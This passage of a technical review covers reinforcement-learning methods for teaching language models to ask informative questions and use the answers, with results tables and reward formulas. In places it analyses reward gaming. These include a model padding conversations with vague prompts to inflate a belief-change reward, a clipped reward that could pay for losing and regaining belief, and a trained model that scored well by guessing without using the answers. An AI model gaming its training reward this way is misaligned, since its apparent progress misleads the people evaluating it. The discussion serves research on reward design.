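The same method gets different results in different papers. Plain imitation of LMRL-Gym's recorded games averaged −16.0 in the original paper, −16.8 in Zhou's and −17.3 in Hong's. That spread of 1.3 points is larger than the gap between the Monte Carlo method and PPO in the original paper. Part of the spread may come from the answerer, which Zhou's team trained from flan-t5-small, a much smaller model than the FLAN-T5-XL described in LMRL-Gym's appendix. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

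In these papers, guessers trained using the results of their games usually beat those trained to imitate every game. This held for GPT-2 in three studies and for Vicuna, although several methods in the ARIA study gave no improvement. The evidence for ranking the more elaborate algorithms is much weaker, because each team that introduced a new method also chose the settings for the competing methods.

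Apart from Zhang, Lu and Jaitly's test, these guessing experiments used the same short lists of targets for training and testing, and all the answerers were models. The scores therefore don't show how well the guessers would do with new targets or human answerers.

GPT-3.5, with no training on the game, already did about as well as the GPT-2 guesser trained with Q-SFT. A method that helps GPT-2 learn to ask sensible questions may add little to a model that already asks them.

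## Giving credit to individual questions

With a single score for the whole game, the useless question about inanimate objects in the river game gets as much credit as the questions that helped. Turn-level rewards avoid this by scoring each question for what it achieved, so the training program has to measure progress before the game ends.

### Training on pairs of questions

Expected information gain is one such measure, and Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used it to build training data. In their version of twenty questions, the guesser sees a list of eight items from two categories, such as four mammals and four items of clothing. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model, wrote the questions and predicted the answer for every item on the list. If a question split the items evenly, it had the maximum gain of 1 bit and became part of the game.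 Otherwise, the model wrote another question.

The team collected 55,000 pairs of questions from 10,000 such games. In each pair, one question split the possibilities evenly and the other gained less than 0.8 bits. They then trained the same model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better question more likely and the worse one less likely. Both questions come from the same point in the game, so luck later in the game can't affect the comparison.

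The two questions in a pair differ greatly in quality. The recorded games move from eight candidates to four and then two, and even a 2/6 split of eight or a 1/3 split of four gains 0.81 bits. The worse question must therefore single out one item of eight or fail to divide the candidates. The training mainly teaches the model to avoid very poor questions, and teaches it little about choosing between two decent ones.

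The researchers compared this with imitation of games made up only of evenly splitting questions:

| Test items | Wins, untrained | Wins, imitation | Wins, pairs | Questions per win, untrained | Questions per win, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the training categories | 56.7% | 46.6% | 68.9% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Everyday things | 51.1% | 42.2% | 61.1% | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Celebrities | 71.1% | 46.7% | 72.2% | 7.6 | 5.1 |

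Training on pairs made the questions more informative on all three sets, and the guesser needed about two fewer questions per win. When the answer to the first question was no, the trained model usually asked about the category that remained, while the untrained model's next question tended to gain little information. Imitation also shortened the games the model won, but it won fewer games.

These are still poor results for a game with eight visible candidates. A player who read out the list would win every time, after 4.5 guesses on average. The trained guesser must have lost track of what it had already learned, and a reward for the expected gain of a question doesn't correct that. The benefit was also less clear on a list of 29 varied items, where wins rose from five games (17.2%) to nine (31.0%) but the average gain per question fell slightly.

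A program that calculates the probabilities itself is a more reliable source of good questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote one for three games in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. In one game, the player must work out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of 24 possible inputs. The model solved none of these puzzles before training and 92% after learning to imitate only the program's tests and final answers.

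Li and colleagues also varied how the program chose its questions. Models that imitated questions with high expected gain consistently did better than models that imitated random ones, so the choice of questions mattered, not just the format of the games. But the program needs a complete description of what could be hidden and how the hidden item determines the answers, and the model's new skill didn't carry over to a game left out of training.

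### Rewarding a rise in the model's belief

Auzina and colleagues need neither a list of candidates nor a program that calculates probabilities. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, uses the model's own belief in the target. The training program knows the target, although the guesser doesn't. After each answer, it gives the model the conversation so far, adds the words "Is the secret", and measures the probability that the model would continue with the target's name. The change in belief is the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one:

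$$\Delta_t=\ln\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

Here b_t is the belief after answer t. If an answer raises it from 0.01 to 0.08, the change is ln 8, or 2.08. Because the change is based on a ratio, an early question can earn a substantial reward even though the target remains unlikely.

Averaged over all 16 possible targets, this measure equals the question's expected information gain. If the target is a robin, for example, asking whether it is a bird raises the belief in "robin" from 1/16 to 1/4, which increases its log probability by ln 4, or 2 bits. In any single game, though, the reward depends on the answer, so a question that gets a lucky answer is still rewarded more than its expected information gain.

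The reward for turn t has three parts:

$$r_t=r_{\text{win}}+\lambda\max(\Delta_t,0)+r_{\text{penalties}}$$

The first is 2 on every turn of a won game and 0 on every turn of a lost one. The second is the change in belief, with falls counted as zero, multiplied by a weight λ of 0.1. The third contains the turn penalty and the deductions for repeated and invalid questions. The guesser plays each word 16 times, and the program applies GRPO's formula to each turn separately instead of to whole games. The fourth question of one game is therefore compared with the fourth questions of the others. Suppose there are only four games and no penalties, and the guesser wins two. In one won game and one lost game, the fourth question raises the belief from 0.01 to 0.08. In the other two, it leaves the belief unchanged.

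| Game | Effect of the fourth question | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | belief rises eightfold | 2.2 | +1.1 |
| Won | no change | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| Lost | belief rises eightfold | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Lost | no change | 0 | −1.1 |

At this setting, the result of the game usually outweighs the belief reward, so the useless question in the won game still gets a strong positive weight and the useful question in the lost game still gets a strong negative one. The belief reward only adjusts the weights among games with the same result. This adjustment matters most when the guesser loses all 16 games, because whole-game GRPO can then compare only penalties, while the belief reward can still identify the questions that made progress.

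Before training with this reward, Auzina's team checked that a model's belief in the target tracks progress. They measured the beliefs of two small Qwen3 models after each answer in games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The belief in the target rose over the course of a game, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. In another test, the guesser wrote eight questions at each turn, and a program got an answer to each and kept the question whose answer raised the belief most. This increased the success rate for all three models tested. The method can't be used in real play because the program has to know the target, but the result supports using the measure in training.

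### What the belief reward added in twenty questions

The final test used 433 words that the guesser had not trained on, with eight games per word:

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| Imitation | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then whole-game GRPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Imitation, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

An appendix gives the last result as 35.7%, so the advantage over whole-game GRPO is either 9 or 11 percentage points for the larger model. Auzina and colleagues tried several learning rates and averaging methods for whole-game GRPO and used the best, so the baseline is less likely to be badly tuned. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 14.4% of its games without training on this version of the game, in which mentioning the target is enough to win.

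Part of the advantage came from winning more often on words the guesser could already find. The 4-billion-parameter model found 64.0% of the words at least once in eight games after ΔBelief-RL and 59.1% after whole-game GRPO.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since ΔBelief-RL adds a reward for belief and compares games turn by turn, while whole-game GRPO does neither. The smaller model scored eight points higher with ΔBelief-RL than with whole-game GRPO, even though its belief in the target rose no faster during play than it had before reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the turn-by-turn comparison.

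The weight on the belief reward has to be small. Training was stable at 0.05, worked best at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 and above. The raw changes in belief ranged from about −22 to 24, so at a weight of 0.1 the largest reward for one question is about 2.4, already slightly more than the 2 points for winning. At 0.5 it would be about 12, and a guesser could score more by causing one large jump in belief than by finding the word.

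### Losing belief and regaining it

Counting falls as zero has a possible side effect. Suppose the belief in the target starts at 0.01 and changes as follows:

| Question | Belief after the answer | Change | Change with falls counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Total | | 2.77 | 4.16 |

The belief ends 16 times as high as it started, and the true changes add up to ln 16, or 2.77. Counting the fall as zero raises the total to 4.16. A guesser that went straight from 0.01 to 0.16 would get 2.77, so losing belief and regaining it earns more than steady progress.

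Without this clipping, the detour would earn nothing extra. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, use a theorem about rewards of the form

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)$$

where φ is any function of the belief and γ is the discount factor. Adding such a reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. With φ = ln b and γ = 1, these are the unclipped changes in the table. Each intermediate belief appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. In a game that ends after a fixed number of turns, the last belief remains in the sum, and the theorem then holds exactly only if the designer gives φ the same value at the end of every game. Clipping removes some of the minus terms, so the intermediate beliefs no longer cancel.

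But ΔBelief-RL never adds up the belief rewards of a game. Apart from the final result, the weight it gives each question depends only on that turn. The second question in the table gets a belief reward of 0, which puts it below any question that raised the belief on the same turn of another game, so training discourages it. The third question gets too much credit for raising the belief again after it fell, but nothing encourages the guesser to lower the belief deliberately. An algorithm that added later rewards to earlier turns would have the full problem. Even then, the extra 1.39 would be worth only 0.14 after weighting, and the turn penalty for two additional questions would cancel 0.10 of that.

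Auzina and colleagues report no such cycling in their training curves and reward tests. As training went on, the guesser asked fewer questions per game and repeated fewer of them, whereas cycling would increase both. Training also worked better with clipping than with the changes left unclipped, because large negative values could overwhelm the reward for winning.

Another reason to ignore falls is that the question often didn't cause them. A truthful yes or no can't rule out the target, so a guesser that updated its belief correctly would never become less sure of it. A fall usually means that the answerer made a mistake or the model misread the answer. The question may have contributed if it was confusing, as with the "red apple like a Granny Smith".

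A separate risk is that the model in training also supplies the beliefs used to score it, so the reward can drift as the model changes. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* notes this problem with its own reward for single questions. Auzina's team tried a version based on a slower-changing copy of the model. This version trained worse, but it also produced large negative values, so the test doesn't show whether a more stable source of beliefs would help.

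### Counting the candidates an answer removes

If a program can list all the candidates, it can measure progress without consulting the model's belief. In *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the guesser has ten turns to find a secret number, between 1 and 100 in training. It can ask about properties such as size, divisibility and whether the number is even, and GPT-4o-mini answers. After each answer, a program removes the numbers that don't fit and shows the guesser the rest. The guesser solves the game when only the secret number is left.

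The main reward is the share of the remaining candidates that the answer eliminates. If a fraction p of the candidates would get a yes, the expected share is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

| Question about 1 to 100 | Left after yes / no | Expected share eliminated | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 50? | 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Is it divisible by 10? | 10 / 90 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Is it 37? | 1 / 99 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

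Both measures favour an even split. The method also gives small bonuses for new questions and for matching the question to the right source of clues, penalises repeats, and gives a larger bonus for solving the game, especially early. Like ΔBelief-RL, it compares the rewards for the same turn across several games.

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way. For comparison, they trained another copy with whole-game GRPO on the same rewards, added up over each game:

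| Guesser | Games solved | New questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, whole-game GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 43.1% | 25.4% |

Whole-game GRPO helped the model solve more games, but the model asked as many useless questions as before, as expected if useless questions in successful games get credit. ECHO halved the share of useless questions. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is within the variation between runs, but matching that model is remarkable for such a small one. About 61% of the clues it received concerned the size of the number, so it had largely learned to narrow the range step by step. It could still improve, since halving the range perfectly each time would take at most eight questions, even in the tests that included numbers up to 200.

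This comparison isolates the value of turn-level credit better than the twenty questions comparison does, because both versions of the model received the same rewards. But adding up the rewards favours the slower of two successful games, which puts whole-game GRPO at a disadvantage. Two questions that cut 100 numbers to 10 and then to 1 earn 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total, while seven halvings earn about 3.5, and the bonus for finishing early adds back only 0.5. ECHO avoids this problem because it doesn't add up the rewards. A logarithmic reward would avoid it too, because the rewards would total ln 100 however many questions the model asked.

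### Why a total score is a noisy guide

Nath and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can infer about one question from the total score of a game. Let G be that total and A the credit the question deserves, meaning how much better it was than the guesser's usual question at that point. A method that sees only the total has to estimate A with some function φ(G). Its smallest possible average squared error is

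$$\min_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(G)-A)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(A\mid G)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the variation in deserved credit among games with the same total. Suppose two equally common games both end with a total of 3. In one, the third question halved the candidates and deserves +1. In the other, it eliminated no candidates and deserves −1, but a lucky question later made up for it. Any method that uses only the total must give the third question the same credit in both games, and the best estimate is 0, which is off by 1 in each.

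This result explains why whole-game training is slow, not that it must fail. The theorem concerns the estimate from a single game, whereas training averages over many. A useless question that appears equally often in good and bad games ends up with a weight near zero, as "Is it an animal?" did under GRPO. But a particular question in a particular position may come up only once or twice, which leaves little to average.

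The other half of the theorem shows how much a guesser can lose by ignoring the answers. In a game constructed for the proof, every answer reveals which move will produce the next clue. A guesser that uses the answers always wins, while one that ignores them wins a ten-step game with probability at most 1 in 512. That gap applies to the constructed game, not to twenty questions in general.

### Building from incomplete descriptions

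The second test of ECHO is a building task called CRAFT. Three language models each see one side of a target structure made of blocks and describe it to a builder, the model in training, which has 20 turns to construct the whole structure. The builder can place a block, remove one, or ask a clarifying question. A program suggests up to eight correct moves based on the descriptions.

The main reward is how much closer a move brings the blocks to the target, with a small additional reward for clarifying questions. No program counts the possible structures here. On 20 new structures, a 7-billion-parameter builder trained with ECHO made one of the suggested moves 71.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% after whole-game GRPO and 49.5% before training. Its games took 16.2 turns, compared with 17.8 after whole-game GRPO. Nath and colleagues report that the ECHO builder completed more structures than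 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

These results show that turn-level credit can help outside guessing games. They are weaker evidence that it improves question-asking, because a builder can raise its score mainly by choosing better moves from the suggestions.

### Comparing questions from the same position

ΔBelief-RL and ECHO compare the fourth turn of one game with the fourth turn of another, although the guesser may know much more in one game by then. A guesser whose belief in the target is already 0.9 can raise the natural log of that belief by at most 0.11 with a perfect question, while one at 0.01 can raise it by up to 4.6. The guesser that asked better questions early may therefore get lower weights later. ECHO's reward has less of this problem, because going from four candidates to two earns as much as going from 100 to 50.

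Mazzaccara's pairs avoid the problem because both questions follow the same conversation. Newer reinforcement learning methods apply the same idea by generating several alternatives at one point in a game. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does this for clarifying questions. A simulated user answers each question, and the reward is the change the answer causes in the model's log-probabilities.

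*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also removes the luck of the particular answer from the score. In its visual puzzles, the simulator calculates the exact probability of every possible solution from the evidence so far and scores each alternative move against those probabilities. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the player has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. Lifting either of the other two scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores −7.4 whether or not the cylinder is there. Across three models and three sets of tasks, accuracy was on average 18.1 percentage points higher than with whole-game GRPO. But the trained models gathered about as much evidence per step as before training. They did better because they gathered more evidence in total before answering, so the result supports rewarding the decision to continue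 more than it supports rewarding the choice of question.

A question can also be valuable without immediately revealing anything about the target. Asking a driver "Can you open the bonnet?" reveals nothing about why the car vibrates, but the next question may depend on it. The belief reward and the elimination reward would both give it zero. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore adds an estimate of how well the conversation can go from that point. It also caps the immediate reward so one very productive question doesn't dominate training.

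Zhang warns in his survey against equating a question's information gain with its contribution to the result. To measure that contribution, a program would have to return repeatedly to the same position, ask a different question and continue the game. Turn-level rewards are a substitute that takes less computation.

### What each method has to know

The rewards depend on different information, which limits where developers can use them:

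| Method | What training requires | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | A list of candidates and a predicted answer for each | An even split |
| Auzina and colleagues | The target and a model whose belief responds sensibly to answers | A rise in belief in the target |
| Nath and colleagues, number game | A list of candidates and a program that updates it | The share of candidates eliminated |
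| Sin and colleagues | Exact probabilities for all possible solutions | The move those probabilities favour |

"Which San Jose?" would suit any of them, because there are two known candidates and each answer has a clear meaning. A vague request to fix a program has no list of candidates, but a belief reward is still possible if the developer has a correct solution. A holiday plan is harder, since many plans could be equally good. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in one reference answer could make the model's answers less varied in such cases. Wan and colleagues avoid this by having the model predict facts about the user instead. Their simulated users have hidden traits, such as a learning style, and the model is rewarded for predicting them better during the conversation.

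Rewarding any change in the model's predictions would be easier than checking the change against a known target, but also easier to exploit. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards questions whose answers change what the model is likely to do next, describes how a model could keep asking "Could you tell me more?" and get long replies that change its predictions a great deal without supplying the one detail it needs.

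## Using the answers, and why training can stall

Choosing a question and updating on its answer are separate abilities, and a guesser can be good at one and bad at the other. Even a perfect question doesn't help if the guesser ignores the answer. Suppose the target is a mouse, a bear, a robin or an ostrich, and the guesser has two questions and one guess. It can always identify the animal by asking "Is it a bird?" and "Is it bigger than a dog?" if it uses both answers.

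If the target is the ostrich, one guesser might ask both questions, hear yes twice and then guess the bear. Its questions were perfect, but it forgot the first answer. Another guesser might ask whether the target is alive and whether it is an animal. It correctly concludes that all four animals are still possible, so it has to pick one at random. Over many games, the win rates would be:

| | Uses the answers | Ignores the answers |
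|---|---|---|
| Good questions | 100% | 25% |
| Useless questions | 25% | 25% |

If a guesser can neither ask useful questions nor use the answers, improving only one of these abilities doesn't make it win more often. Training on the result of the game can then stall, because it can reinforce a change only if that change leads to more wins.

### Testing the two abilities separately

Researchers can find out which ability is missing by replacing one of them with a better version. Li and colleagues did this in a film recommendation task. A simulated user gives hidden weights to eight attributes of a film. The model asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. After training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the questions and recommendations of a program that calculates probabilities, the team tested these combinations:

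| Questions | Recommendation | Best film chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Trained model | 8.5% |
| Program | Trained model | 8.5% |
| Trained model | Near-exact calculation | 30.5% |
| Program | Near-exact calculation | 47.3% |

Better questions made no difference while the model was choosing the film. Better use of the answers more than tripled its success, and better questions helped only after that.

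In another of the team's games, the player guesses a word from a list of 40 and gets feedback on each letter. In 80% of games, the feedback on the untrained model's first three guesses ruled out all but one word, yet the model needed 32 attempts on average. More than half of its attempts repeated an earlier guess. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a similar failure in twenty questions, where the answers pointed to a bear-like animal but the model did not retain that conclusion.

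Li's team got much better results by training the model to write out its belief before each move. The model then chose the best film 34.5% of the time and found the word in 3.4 attempts, compared with 19.2 after imitation without written beliefs. Its remaining errors with films came mostly from repeated or uninformative questions. In the word game, they were rare mistakes in tracking which words were still possible. In about 2% of games, the model crossed out the right word, then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts.

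### How self-locking happens

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, argue that training on results can stall when both abilities are weak. They call this information self-locking. In the game with four animals, suppose the guesser asks the good questions in a fraction q of games and independently uses the answers in a fraction u. Its win rate is

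$$0.25+0.75\,q\,u$$

With q and u both at 0.1, it wins 25.75% of games. Doubling q adds only 0.75 percentage points, which is hard to detect among so many lucky guesses. If u were 0.9, the same change would add 6.75 points. Training then stalls in four steps:

1. The model occasionally asks a useful question but misuses the answer, so it wins no more often.
2. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the question.
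3. Most questions stay useless, so the model gets little practice in using informative answers.
4. Its updating stays weak, which hides the value of the next useful question.

Zou's team looked for this pattern in two tasks. In the first, the model estimates the weight a user gives each attribute of a film. At each turn it picks two films and two or three attributes, and asks which film the user prefers based only on those attributes. If one film is better on all of them, every user prefers it and the answer reveals nothing about the weights. They therefore counted a question as informative only if each film was better on at least one attribute. The team measured updating by how much closer the model's estimate moved to the true weights.

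The second task, MediQ, begins with a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. The model questions a simulated patient and scores each answer as it goes. The team counted the new clinical facts that each question brought out, and measured updating by the change in the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one.

During ordinary reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, the reward rose in both tasks, but the model's updating improved only slightly and its questions didn't improve. Zou and colleagues then kept the questions fixed and had either the model or a stronger updater process the answers. The link between informative questions and higher rewards was much clearer with the stronger updater, as the explanation predicts.

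The model could raise its reward without better questions by guessing from the opening description. To test this in MediQ, the team replaced every reply from the patient with "unknown":

| Model | Normal replies | All replies "unknown" | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 30.5% | 10.8 |
| After | 61.0% | 55.5% | 5.5 |

Training raised the score without any answers by 25 points, more than it raised the score with them. The trained model also stuck to its initial judgement more often. (The main results give ordinary reinforcement learning a score of only 50.5% on MediQ, so this test may come from a different run.)

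### What the theorem limits

Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the two abilities can improve. Let I be how much the model's questions would raise the belief in the right answer if a perfect reasoner processed the replies. Let C be how much the model's own belief in the right answer rises during an episode, counting only the increases. When both are small, one training update of size η can improve them by at most about

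$$\Delta I\le \eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le \eta\,(\beta_1 I+\beta_2 C)$$

where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. The first limit is zero if the model never learns anything from the replies, however good its questions are. The second is close to zero if both abilities are.

These limits rise as the abilities improve, so the theorem predicts a slow start rather than a permanent stall. One of its simplifying assumptions is that harmful changes in belief don't depend on which question the model asked, although the answer to a confusing question is probably easier to misread.

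### Shifting credit within an episode

The team's remedy, AREW, labels individual steps as helpful or unhelpful. In MediQ, a question gets +1 if the patient provides information and −1 if the patient can't answer or the model has asked it before. An update generally gets +1 if it moves the model's belief in the right direction and −1 if it doesn't, which the training program can check because it knows the right answer. AREW then adjusts the weight that training gives each step:

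$$A_t\leftarrow A_t+\begin{cases}+\lambda/P & \text{for a helpful step}\\-\lambda/N & \text{for an unhelpful step}\end{cases}$$

P and N are the numbers of helpful and unhelpful steps in the episode, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a model loses after asking one helpful question and three unhelpful ones, each with a weight of −0.5. With λ = 0.6, the helpful question's weight rises to +0.1 and the others fall to −0.7 each. The total is still −2, so AREW moves credit between steps without changing the reward, unlike the turn-level rewards described earlier. AREW has no effect if all the steps in an episode have the same label.

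The labels are easy to produce but crude. In FloDial, a troubleshooting task, a question gets +1 if the answer is yes, 0 if it is no and −1 if it is "unknown". A no can rule out as many faults as a yes, but AREW gives it no credit.

The table shows scores out of 100 for two models trained with PPO, with and without AREW. In the full version of the film task, every comparison covers all the attributes, so the model only has to choose the films.

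| Task | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, AREW | Llama, PPO | Llama, AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Film preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Film preferences, full version with eight attributes | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Film preferences, full version with six attributes | 32.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
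| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

AREW's gains for Llama were largest where ordinary training had barely improved on the untrained model, as the theory suggests. AREW added less where PPO had already worked. With eight attributes, PPO alone raised Llama's score from 3.1 to 55.2, and labelling only the questions added 0.4 points. Labelling the updates as well gave a better result in 11 of the 14 comparisons.

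AREW also improved the questions. With three attributes per question, only about 5% of Qwen's questions were informative after ordinary training, compared with 83% after AREW. This comparison is partly circular, because AREW rewarded the same property the team measured. When GPT-5 judged the questions independently, AREW still did much better on this task (0.67 against 0.18), but only slightly better on MediQ (0.34 against 0.28).

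To test how much the labels' accuracy matters, the team flipped some of them at random in the three-attribute task. The score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% flipped, but was 65.0 with 20%. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information, yet the score of 30.3 was still 12 points above ordinary PPO. Results on this task evidently vary a lot between runs, so some of the smaller gains in the table could be due to chance. If λ, which sets the strength of the adjustment, was too low, training stayed stuck, and if it was too high, performance eventually collapsed.

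Self-locking can also affect which actions a model takes. In a simulated helpdesk for a telephone company, both the model and the customer could carry out repairs. Under ordinary PPO, the model increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less, so it didn't learn to solve problems that required them. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

### Ending an episode once it has stalled

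T³, an earlier method from the same group, deals with episodes that start well and then go wrong. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, assume that a model's updates get worse as its belief gets further from the truth. They prove that under this and other assumptions a model can enter a "belief trap", after which it is no longer expected to make progress. The word game in which the model crossed out the right word and then repeated one guess is a simple example.

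The wasted turns can also reduce the credit that earlier questions receive. In PPO, a question's credit depends partly on how the predicted score changes afterwards. Suppose three good questions each raise the predicted score by 0.1, then ten wasted turns each lower it by 0.05. The total change is −0.2, so training discourages even the first good question. Counting only the changes before the wasted turns gives +0.3.

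T³ therefore ends a training episode when progress appears to have stopped. The sign of this depends on the task:

- In a number-guessing game like Mastermind, the model makes a guess that contradicts earlier feedback.
- In a game about hidden logic circuits, three turns in a row eliminate no candidates.
- In puzzles with yes-or-no questions about a strange event, the model gets five "unknown" replies in a row.
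- In film preference tasks, the model's estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

With Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, T³ raised accuracy in the number game from 61.3% to 91.4%. In film recommendation, ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 12.0%, while GRPO with T³ reached 32.7%. But T³ added less than one point to GRPO's score for estimating film preferences, and only slightly helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B. Zou and colleagues suggest that weaker models fall into the trap so early that few useful turns remain to learn from.

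Part of T³'s benefit comes from shorter episodes. In the circuit game, PPO scored 61.7% alone and 77.8% with T³. Randomly ending episodes with a 10% chance at each turn raised PPO's score to 69.0%, but a 50% chance lowered it to 13.2%. T³ preserves the credit for early questions, but it doesn't teach the model how to interpret the answer it misunderstood.

### When the model asks but still answers wrongly

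In more realistic conversations, Su and Healey (2026) found that models learned to ask for missing information much faster than they learned to answer correctly (*Clarification Is Not Enough*). They used PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about companies' financial reports. In one, the user asks for net sales from "cream and other", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019, so the assistant should ask which year.

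Su and Healey fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. GPT-4o played the user and judged the final answers. To separate the decision to ask from what followed, the researchers also calculated accuracy only for the cases in which the model had correctly chosen whether to ask:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Right answer after asking | Right answer to a clear question, when it answers directly |
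|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.3% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Llama, after | 68.1% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, before training | 5.3% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen, after | 71.3% | 18.0% | 35.7% |

Out of 100 ambiguous questions, the trained Llama asked for clarification on 68 but answered only 19 correctly. In another test, the researchers gave a Llama model GPT-4o's explanation of whether to ask. The model then asked for clarification on 96% of ambiguous questions, but only 13% of its answers after asking were correct.

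The paper concludes that the main remaining problem is interpreting the user's reply. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model asked for the wrong detail. A model that asked about the product instead of the year would count as having made the right choice but never learn the year. The models also struggled with clear questions, which often require arithmetic. If Llama had answered as accurately after asking as it did on clear questions, it would have got about 26 of the 100 right instead of 19. Most of its errors after asking may therefore have little to do with clarification. A cleaner test would supply the correct clarifying question and the user's reply, then measure only the final answer.

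### What to measure besides the number of questions

A model may ask fewer questions because they have improved or because it has learned to guess from the opening message. The tests above can tell these apart:

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Have an ideal updater use the answers to the model's questions | The questions don't bring out enough information |
| Give the model good questions with their answers | The model can't use the information |
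| Replace the answers with "unknown" | The model's result hardly depends on the answers |

A model can also update correctly and then act against its own belief. Sin and colleagues had models list the answers they still considered possible before each move in visual puzzles. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still named several answers, the untrained models committed to one on 3 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and puzzle set. Training that rewarded the right moves cut this to between 0.1 and 2.2%, although the lists didn't become consistently more accurate. Rewarding only the accuracy of the lists didn't improve the results. Researchers therefore also need to compare a model's actions with its stated beliefs.

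Confidence alone is a poor measure of updating, because a model that sticks to its first guess can be very confident. In an example from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), reasoning made a model less certain of a location on a grid but led it to a much better move.

An ideal updater is rarely available for real conversations, but developers can still change the user's reply and check whether the result changes. If the assistant asks "Which San Jose?", it should list different flights for "Costa Rica" than for "California".

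## Deciding when to stop asking and answer

A model can ask a good question, use the answer correctly and still stop too soon. Suppose a user asks for a flight to San Jose without giving the country or date. The assistant asks which San Jose, is told "Costa Rica", and lists tomorrow's flights without asking for the date. Training on guessing games could reduce such premature answers, but only if the game penalizes stopping at the wrong moment.

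### Measuring premature answers, needless questions and confidence

A premature answer, given while the information still fits more than one possibility, can be right by luck, so accuracy alone can't identify it. For example, in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Yepeng Huang, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only the opening description of each patient in the MediQ task and didn't let it ask questions. It still chose the right answer in 58 to 69% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full description. To count premature answers, researchers have to check what information the model had when it answered.

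A question is needless if no reply could change the model's answer. Researchers need to count both needless questions and premature answers, because a model can avoid premature answers by always asking, or avoid needless questions by never asking.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 60 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. In a conversation, averaging over all turns can hide such errors. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence, but is right 60% of the time on the first turn and 100% of the time on the fifth. Over both turns it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) therefore defines a separate calibration error for each turn.

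A well-calibrated model can still stop asking at the wrong time. A model that is 50% sure which San Jose the user means, and is right half the time, is calibrated, but it should still ask before it books a flight.

### Why twenty questions teaches stopping poorly

In plain twenty questions, the guesser never has to recognise that it knows enough to answer. Every game requires questions, and a wrong guess uses one turn, just as a question does. In the version that Auzina and colleagues used for training, the game ends only when the answerer confirms a correct guess or the guesser has used all 20 turns. A guesser with four candidates and four turns left is therefore certain to win by naming them one after another.

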